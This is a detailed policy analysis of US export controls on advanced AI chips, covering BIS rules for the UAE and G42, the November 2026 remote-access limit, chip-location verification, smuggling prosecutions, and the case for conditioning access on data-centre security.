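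The Federal Register notice gives several reasons for treating the UAE favourably: the country's export controls, its work with BIS against illegal procurement, its help against Iran, and its investments in the United States, which BIS values at over $1 trillion. These may be good reasons to trust a government, but they don't show that a particular building is secure, and a reader can't tell how much weight security had in the decision.

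An approved company also remains subject to the EAR's rules on prohibited users and uses. G42 can't pass its chips to a Chinese military laboratory just because it received them without a licence. The exemption may not cover chips that G42 rents out, because it applies only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the list. Under the EAR's usual definition, an end user is someone who receives the goods, so a cloud customer doesn't count. But BIS now uses the term "remote end users" in its other chip rules. If it applied that term here, G42 would need a licence for chips it planned to rent to an unlisted local bank. The usual definition makes more sense here, since renting out chips is a large part of G42's business.

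### Must G42 become an American company?

G42 and Core42 hold their approval only until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. In the introduction to the rule, BIS says that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. But the regulation itself has no condition about becoming U.S. companies, and makes the approval expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice. G42 could therefore move its headquarters to the United States in March and still lose its approval in April if BIS published no notice, so it should get a written notice before relying on the move.

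BIS also does not explain what would make G42 a US company. Three meanings are possible, and they differ greatly in cost:

1. G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware, which takes a few days.
2. It could move its real headquarters, including its senior managers, to the United States.
3. Its Emirati owners could sell control to Americans.

A Delaware parent would give American courts and regulators a company to pursue, but G42 could keep the same owners, staff and server halls. Moving the managers would put G42's decision-makers within reach of American law. A sale would do most to reduce the Emirati government's influence, but is the hardest to imagine because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Most chip rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the second meaning, moving the managers, fits best with the rest of the EAR.

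None of these changes would add guards, isolate each customer's data or replace firmware. BIS would be using nationality as a substitute for security, much as it did in Supplement No. 10 when it let German and American operators keep advanced weights in countries where local operators could not. Nationality is easy to check and gives Washington more control over the company, but an American company can still protect its servers badly.

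### The rule of November 2026

The rule that abolished the published standard took effect on 19 November 2026. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order changed the government's term. BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a rule BIS has to interpret and enforce. WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

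The rule's main control limits remote access to 12 million TPP for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world if the exporter knows of the arrangement. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The threshold in H100s is:

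12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

757 chips, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers, total just under 12 million TPP, and one more chip would exceed the threshold. The number is the same for the H200. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have roughly 40,000 TPP each, so only about 300 would reach the threshold. The permitted number of chips therefore falls as chips improve.

This is small compared with a modern AI data centre, but it is enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. On 757 such chips, the run would take about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent, without a licence, enough computing power to train a model that would have been among the best open models at the end of 2024, though training a leading model of late 2026 would take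 far more.

Holland & Knight explains that separate sites count as "linked" if physical or digital connections make them work as a single pool. If an operator provides a Beijing company with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Frankfurt and balances the company's work between them, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for restricted customers separate.

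A customer could also divide its rentals among unrelated operators. If it rented 700 chips from each of three companies whose sites were not connected, none would cross the threshold, although the customer would have 2,100 chips. Training one model across the three sites would be difficult and might link them. Running a finished model would be easy, because each site could run its own copy for different users.

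It is also unclear how to count several small customers. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access of all the companies the rule covers, while National Law Review describes the threshold in terms of access for "a company". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 80 H100s at one site, the total under the first reading is 800 and the operator needs a licence, but under the second no company comes close to the limit. A cautious operator would add their chips together.

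BIS says the control also covers non-Chinese customers if they train models for a D:5 company or supply models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rented 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Shenzhen, the data centre providing the chips would therefore need a licence.

The rule can also apply long after delivery. If an operator bought its chips for a local university and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved. National Law Review reports that exporters must now tell recipients about this rule when they ship.

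### Five more countries

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports on the products. The UAE keeps its own arrangement, in which chips need a licence unless everyone receiving and using them is on the approved list.

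The American exemption covers only this destination requirement. WilmerHale points out that data centres run by American companies get no exemption from the limit on remote access. The two controls can therefore give different answers for the same building:

| Case | Does the exporter or operator need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company's site in Malaysia, local customers only | Yes, because of the destination |
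| American company's site in Malaysia, local customers only | No, if the supplier makes its monthly reports |
| American company's site in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s rented to a Beijing company | Yes, because of the customer |
| German company's site in Germany with 5,000 H100s, 500 rented to a Beijing company | No |
| German company's site in Germany with 800 H100s, 500 rented to a Beijing company | Yes, on BIS's reading of an older rule |

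The last case comes from a 2023 rule that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says these words have always covered chips in another company's data centre if such an entity is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The Beijing company has 62.5 percent of the computing power at the German site with 800 chips.

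The new licence requirement for the five countries again gives BIS an occasion to ask a Malaysian or Brazilian operator for better security, as it has not had one since it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. BIS has not published the conditions it will attach to these licences. The new rule specifies the customer information that exporters must collect, but it sets no security standard for networks, buildings or stored model weights.

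BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a less favourable place in the EAR's country groups, and that individual companies could be added to the Entity List. This gives a host government a reason to monitor its data centres even without an agreement with Washington.

### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that provided significant computing power to restricted companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. An operator that misses this deadline may face restrictions on its chip supply.

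BIS has to issue the licence by then, so applying by then is not enough. BIS's ordinary rules give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so even an operator that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without an answer. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify the exact prohibition these licences would lift, or define "significant" for this purpose, though the term seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold.

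Public comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before that deadline. BIS is unlikely to read the comments and correct the rule in four weeks, so operators will have to apply under the present text. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) still describes the rule as BIS first issued it and mentions no amendment.

### What each instrument makes public

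After the rescission, no US legal instrument in force contains a full public security standard for foreign data centres. The table shows what a company could learn about each kind of requirement from the published text.

| Instrument | Cybersecurity | Independence from embargoed countries | Physical security | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement No. 10 (January 2025, rescinded) | Detailed standard | Detailed standard | Detailed standard | Detailed standard for the most advanced closed models |
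| Licences for G42 and Humain (November 2025) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Policy on chips for China (January 2026) | Screening of remote users only | Bans military and other prohibited users | A description, with no minimum | Limits on transfer, but no rules on storage |
| UAE approved list (July 2026) | None | None specific to the list | None | None |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | None | Checks on customers' owners | None | None |

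A company with an empty cell may still have made promises that are not in the published text. G42 still has its 2024 security agreement with Microsoft, and BIS may have attached private conditions to the licences it granted. But people outside the governments and companies can't rely on such promises, because they haven't seen them.

### Predictability, flexibility and secrecy

Operators value predictability because they choose a site, design its walls and buy its network equipment long before the chips arrive. A published standard lets them plan for the right doors and storage systems, whereas a company that learns the conditions from a draft licence may have to rebuild a finished hall or replace thousands of switches. Lenders and insurers also can't judge how likely a site is to get its chips when the conditions aren't known in advance.

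Publication alone does not make a policy predictable, though. BIS abandoned Supplement No. 10 four months after publishing it. It had also granted the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix an older form of validated status, a published permission to receive American chipmaking equipment without separate licences. In August 2025 it gave them 120 days' notice that it was withdrawing that status, which it later replaced with yearly approvals.

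BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule is even harder to plan for. National Law Review objects that the rule never expressly covered renting computing power, and that many companies reasonably thought such rentals were legal, a view BIS's own advice had supported. BIS now tells companies that broke the rule under its new reading to report themselves. A business that followed the earlier advice may have to choose between admitting a violation it did not know about and hoping BIS does not ask about its rentals.

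Guidance can change even faster than a rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that exporters should keep seeking licences for companies with headquarters or parents in Macau and D:5 countries, despite its policy of not enforcing the worldwide requirement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS added that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice". An operator can't base a ten-year business plan on an assurance that BIS could withdraw at any time.

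An individual licence normally lasts four years, and the holder knows exactly what it has agreed to, though BIS can revoke the licence. BIS can also fit the conditions to the site. For example, it could require a damaged-site plan from a data centre within range of Iranian drones but not from one in Norway, or waive the FedRAMP control that confines data to the United States. Each of these changes would take months if BIS had to amend a regulation.

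Individual licences create a lot of work for officials. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from its China policy, few enough to review individually. Licences for five countries with busy data-centre markets could bring many more. If BIS has too few specialists to read the security plans, it may leave applicants waiting or approve the plans with standard conditions, which it could just as well publish.

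Once an approved list exists, it is the quickest form for everyone, because a supplier only has to check a name before shipping. But a company is either on the list or off it, so BIS cannot impose a lesser penalty for a minor failure. Removing G42 for leaving one alarm unrepaired would damage relations with the UAE far more than the fault justified, and G42 knows this. BIS would do better to set conditions whose breach carries a penalty short of removal, such as a smaller quota until the company makes repairs.

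Secrecy has some value in all three forms. A thief could use a site's patrol times, its camera blind spots and details of which switches connect its storage systems, which is a reason to keep each site's own plans confidential. Governments also have good reason to hide which customers they suspect of being fronts. But these are poor reasons to hide the general standard, since FedRAMP High, the NSA's advice and the military building rules are already public.

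Secret terms also make it hard to tell whether officials traded security for something else. The Gulf approvals came alongside large investments and military cooperation. If G42 met a demanding standard, publishing a summary would answer its critics with little downside. If officials relaxed the standard for diplomatic reasons, Congress, American allies and any competitor that had paid to meet the stricter version would want to know.

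BIS could combine the three forms by publishing minimum requirements, using licences to add site-specific ones, and listing a company only after it has met both. The site's plans could stay in a confidential annex. The first good opportunity is G42's deadline on 6 April 2027. BIS will have to decide then whether to renew the company's approval, and it could publish the security standard it expects G42 to meet.

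## How compliance abroad can be checked

BIS can attach a security condition to a licence, a list or a published status, but it then has to check whether companies abroad comply. In Supplement No. 10, it planned to rely on the operator's own statements, regular chip counts, yearly outside assessments and visits by its officers. Congress is now close to also requiring chipmakers to check where their chips are.

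### Statements, chip counts and records

Self-certification is the least intrusive method. An operator or exporter signs a statement that it meets the conditions, without an inspection visit. Under paragraph 11, the operator also had to notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, so much of the system depended on companies reporting themselves. A signed statement doesn't reveal violations, but it makes lying riskier, because a person who wilfully breaks US export law faces up to 20 years in prison. That threat matters much more to a company with American executives, customers or bank accounts than to a shell company whose directors live somewhere that won't extradite them.

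Paragraph 10 required the operator to report, every 1 February and 1 August, how many chips of each type it had bought, moved and installed, and how many it had lost, scrapped or resold. BIS could compare these figures with the sellers' records. If Nvidia had sold 20,000 chips to an operator that reported 15,000, someone would have to explain the other 5,000. But an operator that had secretly sold 5,000 chips could report them as installed. BIS asked for "quantities and types" and did not mention serial numbers, so an inspector could not have learned from the report alone which chips to look for.

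The paragraph also seems to contain a drafting mistake. BIS asked the operator for a count of the chips installed in every country except Macau, the D:5 countries "and countries not listed" among the close partners. Read literally, this exception covers Malaysia and the UAE, where the count would have been most useful. The operator still had to report its total computing power in those countries, and BIS presumably wanted the chip count too.

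BIS could also ask to see the five-year records that paragraph 11 required. These are most useful when an investigator can compare them with records the operator did not write, such as electricity bills. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips at full load need roughly 25 megawatts before cooling. If a site reports 20,000 chips but has never drawn more than 5 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or no longer there. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

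The November 2026 rule moved part of the reporting from the buyer to the seller. National Law Review (2026) explains that a company shipping chips to an American-owned recipient in one of the five newly controlled countries must report each month on the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the date. These reports arrive sooner than twice-yearly accounts, and the buyer can't alter them. But they cover only the delivery, so they can't show whether the chips are still in the building a year later.

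### Outside assessors

Paragraph 14(b) required a yearly attestation from a FedRAMP-recognised assessor that had already taken at least one provider through certification at the High level.

Assessors read the operator's policies, interview staff and test a sample of systems. They can find an administrator account without two-factor authentication, a log that nobody reviews, or a guard post left empty at night. FedRAMP High also requires an inventory of equipment, so an assessor could compare part of it with the machines in the racks.

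However, the attestation covered only the NIST controls. No assessor had to confirm that the operator had removed its Huawei switches, disclosed its shareholders or limited the output rate of its model weights. For those conditions, BIS would have relied on the operator's word and whatever its own officers found. BIS could have closed much of this gap at little extra cost by extending the attestation to all of Part II, since an assessor already had to visit.

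The assessor also has a conflict of interest, because the operator chooses and pays it. The risk of losing FedRAMP recognition gives the assessor a reason to be careful. But the assessor arrives on an agreed date and relies heavily on documents the operator supplies. This approach works well for finding an honest company's mistakes but poorly for catching a dishonest company.

### Visits by BIS officers

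In an end-use check, a US official visits the buyer. BIS can do this before a sale, to find out whether it is a real business, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there and are being used as the exporter declared.

American officers have no powers on foreign soil, so they need the host government's consent to check a company there. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins the process of putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes the company ineligible for licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

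An officer who visits will probably detect a large diversion if they have a list of serial numbers and pick from it at random. If an operator has secretly sold 200 of its 20,000 chips, an officer who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the operator has sold only 20, the chance falls to about 26 percent.

The officer also has to check that the servers are real. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. They alleged that the group set out thousands of non-working dummy servers to pass inspections and used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels. An officer would have exposed the dummies by switching on a random selection of servers and having their chips sign a message, but not by counting boxes and reading labels.

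Even a thorough visit shows only what was in the building that day. The officer can read customer contracts and logs, but can't see who is using the chips remotely.

### How a chip can show where it is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back.
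3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance.

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply takes 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 kilometres of the server. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would need at least 20 milliseconds because it is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. A radio link could carry the signal about 50 percent faster than fibre, so a cautious checker would allow 600 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

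An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because one that takes 25 milliseconds might come from a smuggled chip 2,500 kilometres away or from a chip in its permitted location on a congested line. The chip's processing time adds uncertainty too. If signing the reply takes 5 milliseconds and the checker doesn't know that, it adds 500 kilometres to the possible distance.

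The method is also too coarse to identify a building. The 400-kilometre circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, so a chip could move from an approved hall in Johor to a warehouse on the Indonesian island of Batam and still pass. Adding servers in other places would narrow the area, though rarely to one site.

A smuggler has two main ways to evade the check. He could extract the chip's secret key and put it in a small device in Johor, which would answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting a key is difficult, and he would have to do it for every chip unless he found a flaw they all shared. Disconnecting the chip is easier, so a location rule needs to treat a long silence as a warning and specify who must investigate. The most secure data centres, those with the isolated network of SL5, can't answer an outside server, so they would need a trusted checking device inside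 the building or more frequent visits.

### Nvidia's tool and the bill in Congress

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does some of this. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is not a large share of the chips abroad, since the licences for G42 and Humain alone allow up to 70,000.

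TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the design. An open-source program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the chip can also prove cryptographically that it is genuine. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips that appear in several of the smuggling cases, works with the tool but lacks that feature. BIS would apparently have to trust a program running on a server that the operator controls.

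EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses communication delays to estimate location. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not announced a penalty for neoclouds that refuse to comply. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to them, but that would cost Nvidia revenue.

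Congress may soon require location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

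The bill's effect will depend on which method chipmakers use. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill allows site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips. If a chipmaker can choose sworn statements, the law will add little to self-certification. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that they were also the cheapest. These are good reasons to make signals the default and keep inspections for sites that can't connect.

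The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The act would locate diverted chips but would not let anyone switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That requirement is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia has refused to build. *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports Nvidia's argument that a kill switch would give hackers a way in. This argument is weaker against a chip that only signs a random number, because a hacker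 who misused that function could not stop the chip from working.

### The duty to collect evidence about customers

Neither location checks nor chip counts can detect remote access, so BIS now relies on evidence about customers. The limit on computing power for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries applies when a supplier has "knowledge" of the arrangement. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the arrangement exists, and BIS can infer that awareness when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out.

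A supplier can't protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers. BIS expects it to obtain and keep records of the checks the data centre makes on those customers, including their direct and indirect owners. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters.

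Law firms describe the effect of a refusal differently. National Law Review calls it a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping, which leaves room to do so with other evidence. Katten says the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, which would be harder to overcome. Either way, the supplier can't ship while the questions remain open, so a careful supplier will treat a firm refusal as the end of the sale.

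Some suppliers may go further and avoid whole countries. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, a Lowyat.NET article, says Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If so, honest operators there are losing shipments because dishonest ones are hard to identify.

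### A customer that hides its owner

Suppose a Beijing AI company pays a Singaporean businessman to set up a reseller in his own name. The reseller rents 1,000 H100s, which is above the limit, from a Malaysian data centre and gives the passwords to the Beijing company. The rule covers this arrangement because it applies to access through an intermediary "to or for" a restricted company.

The data centre checks the company register, finds a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, and passes the file to its chip supplier. Nobody has refused to answer and every document is genuine, so the supplier has no obvious reason to suspect anything and the sale goes ahead.

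Asking a customer where its money comes from would reveal more than asking who owns its shares. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s costs about $17.5 million a year. A new reseller with two employees should be able to explain how it funds this and show contracts with its own customers. The data centre could also forbid the reseller to pass on access without approval, and watch for connections that don't match what it has said about its business. A well-advised Beijing company could still forge the contracts and route its traffic through Singapore, but it would have to keep many more false details consistent for years.

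Checking who owns a company may reveal little about its ties to China, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean neocloud, shows. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Yet the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had lent it money through subsidiaries in 2024 and was its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Neither fact is evidence of smuggling, and BIS's advice at the time was that renting out computing power was not an export. But a check of Megaspeed's shareholders alone would have missed its relationship with Alibaba, which is the one that matters most under the new rule.

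### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because its researchers relied on reported deals and other indirect evidence, and had to allow for undetected smuggling.

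The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025. If each chip sold for $35,000, which is a guess, that is about 29,000 chips, or a rate of about 115,000 a year. This is close to the think tank's middle figure, though the two estimates cover different years.

Infobae reports that Nvidia has described the chip diversion that authorities and journalists have found as insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the discovered cases are only a minimum estimate of the total.

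The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration, over chips worth billions of dollars in total. The larger published cases include these:

| Announced | Place | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Two people shipped tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s |
| November 2025 | Florida | Four people sent 400 A100s to China; officers stopped shipments of H100 systems and 50 H200s |
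| December 2025 | Texas | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s; one company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| March 2026 | New York | Three people took part in a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers |
| Late 2026 | California | One man smuggled more than $300 million of Nvidia chips |

The last case comes from Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. These cases are allegations except where defendants pleaded guilty. Assuming $35,000 per chip, the Texas case involved about 4,600 chips and the New York case perhaps 70,000, so a single scheme can involve more chips than all the others combined.

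In these cases the buyers mostly lied about who would receive the chips, and did not break into guarded data centres. The fences, alarms and window bans in Supplement No. 10 would therefore have done little to stop the diversion that prosecutors have found. Serial-number checks, location signals and questions about customers address it directly.

### The Megaspeed investigation

According to the Department of Justice, the Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed the chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

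The two departments published this account on 17 November 2026, 17 months after the visit, and had announced no charges against Megaspeed by then. The company denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. Singapore's police are investigating separately.

Press reports go further than the officials. Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, says a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. If the report is right, the listing did not stop supplies to the wider group. Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed Malaysian customer. This is good evidence that somebody diverted the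 servers, but it does not show who did.

Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce and Justice departments say the investigation shows their vigilance. Both sides could be partly right, since an agency can notice a suspicious company early but lack the evidence or the will to restrict it.

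### How much checking BIS can do

BIS is a small agency for this work. In the early 2020s it had roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. As recently as 2025, one officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries that now need licences. If that officer inspected one large data centre a week and did nothing else, the total would be about 50 a year.

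The Department of Justice says the Commerce Department has raised its financial penalties for export violations eighteen-fold compared with the previous administration. Large fines may deter established companies, but they don't increase the number of site visits, and shell companies that have already dissolved won't pay them.

BIS therefore has to choose carefully which sites to visit. Seller reports, power bills and location signals could each help it identify a few doubtful sites among hundreds, and officers could visit those without warning if the host government agreed. This would be a much better use of scarce officers than sending them to every site in turn.

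### Theft of model weights

These figures are little help in detecting stolen model weights. A smuggled chip is missing from its rack, and somebody may later find it in Shanghai with a serial number that leads back to the seller. But a spy who copies a model leaves the original file in place, so the chip accounts still balance, every location signal is correct, and an officer who counts the servers finds them all.

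Evidence that model weights were stolen from a foreign data centre would have to come from network logs, an assessor who finds an intruder's tools, or an intelligence source. An intruder with enough access may delete the logs, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that the security there is good enough.

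## The argument for conditional access and the objections to it

Nobody can yet measure how much theft or diversion the conditions would prevent, so the case for them depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Large amounts of computing power, and the weights of the best models, give a state power that is worth denying to a rival.
2. Data centres abroad are more exposed to diversion and theft than data centres at home.
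3. Security conditions lower that exposure appreciably.
4. Foreign buyers will accept the conditions, because nobody outside US control sells an equally good product.
5. The gain in security is worth the lost sales, strained alliances and delay.

The first two premises alone would support a ban on exports. Conditional access is better than a ban only if the conditions work, and better than open sale only if buyers accept them at a reasonable cost.

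### Is the power worth denying?

Two administrations that disagree on most other chip policy have cited similar dangers to justify controlling access. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that the January 2025 rule would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while partner countries shared its benefits. In November 2026, BIS justified its rule on remote access by citing much the same dangers as the 2025 rule, and added "algorithmic theft" and disinformation.

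The main objection is that Chinese developers have done well without unrestricted access to the best chips. Their open models were only six to eight months behind in mid-2026, and the controls have given Huawei a protected home market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and that DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.

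Lennart Heim of RAND had answered part of this objection in 2025, arguing that America's real advantage is its total computing power, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more users even if its rival has a model of the same quality. Chinese developers also still depend on American chips for training, the hardest work. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), DeepSeek and its peers largely train their models on Nvidia chips and then run them on Chinese ones. If so, the small gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show that American chips are unimportant, because the Chinese models were partly built with them.

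The Trump administration's own conduct has weakened the premise. An operator in Johor now needs a licence to rent 758 H100s to a Beijing company, but since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider applications to sell H200s, which are at least as good, directly to China in much larger numbers. BIS can reply that it reviews both kinds of application case by case and still keeps Nvidia's newest chips out of China. That policy is defensible, but it treats denial as a matter of degree. The benefit of the security conditions is then to delay a rival by some months, and their costs have to be small enough for that delay to justify them.

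### Are sites abroad more exposed?

Chips are fairly clearly harder to divert from the United States than from other countries. A chip in Texas has to leave the country before a Chinese company can install it in Shanghai, and American police can search the building it is in. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, is already outside the United States, and BIS needs Malaysia's consent to look for it.

Remote access has also grown mostly abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At those shares, renting would add a third and then a half to the capacity China has at home.

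Governments of the affected countries dispute how far this applies to them. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Western companies run most of the country's largest data centres and mainly use the capacity themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the minor outlet Bureaucracy Times, makes the fair point that BIS published no country-by-country evidence when it named Malaysia and four other countries as diversion risks. Several of the smuggling cases US prosecutors have brought also began with exporters in the United States.

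The premise is weaker for the theft of model weights. A hacker can attack a server in Virginia from anywhere, and the best-documented thefts and leaks happened to developers in America and France, because that is where the valuable models were. The extra danger abroad comes from the host state, which can order a local company to hand over a copy of the weights, put its own people on the staff, or decline to investigate a break-in. This danger varies by country. Japan, for example, is not obviously a riskier place for weights than the United States.

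### Do data centres inside the United States face equal terms?

The security requirements do not apply to domestic chip sales. An American company can buy 100,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Texas, and no published federal rule makes the sale depend on FedRAMP High, vetted staff, a perimeter alarm or the absence of Huawei switches. BIS's powers cover exports, so it could not have imposed Supplement No. 10 on a domestic site.

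The Biden administration tried to set terms for some domestic sites. On 14 January 2025, the day before BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, directing the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies that would build very large AI data centres. The companies had to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order also provided for evaluating the national-security implications of models developed there. But it applied only to federal land, so developers that built on private land did not have to meet its requirements.

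President Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025, before any data centre had opened under it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, still offers federal land but focuses on faster permits and sets no comparable security criteria for the companies that build there. Leases on military bases remain subject to the Defense Department's own security needs.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the same day, calls for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, but mainly for military and intelligence work. The plan does not bind private companies, and NIST's draft on AI data centres is also voluntary.

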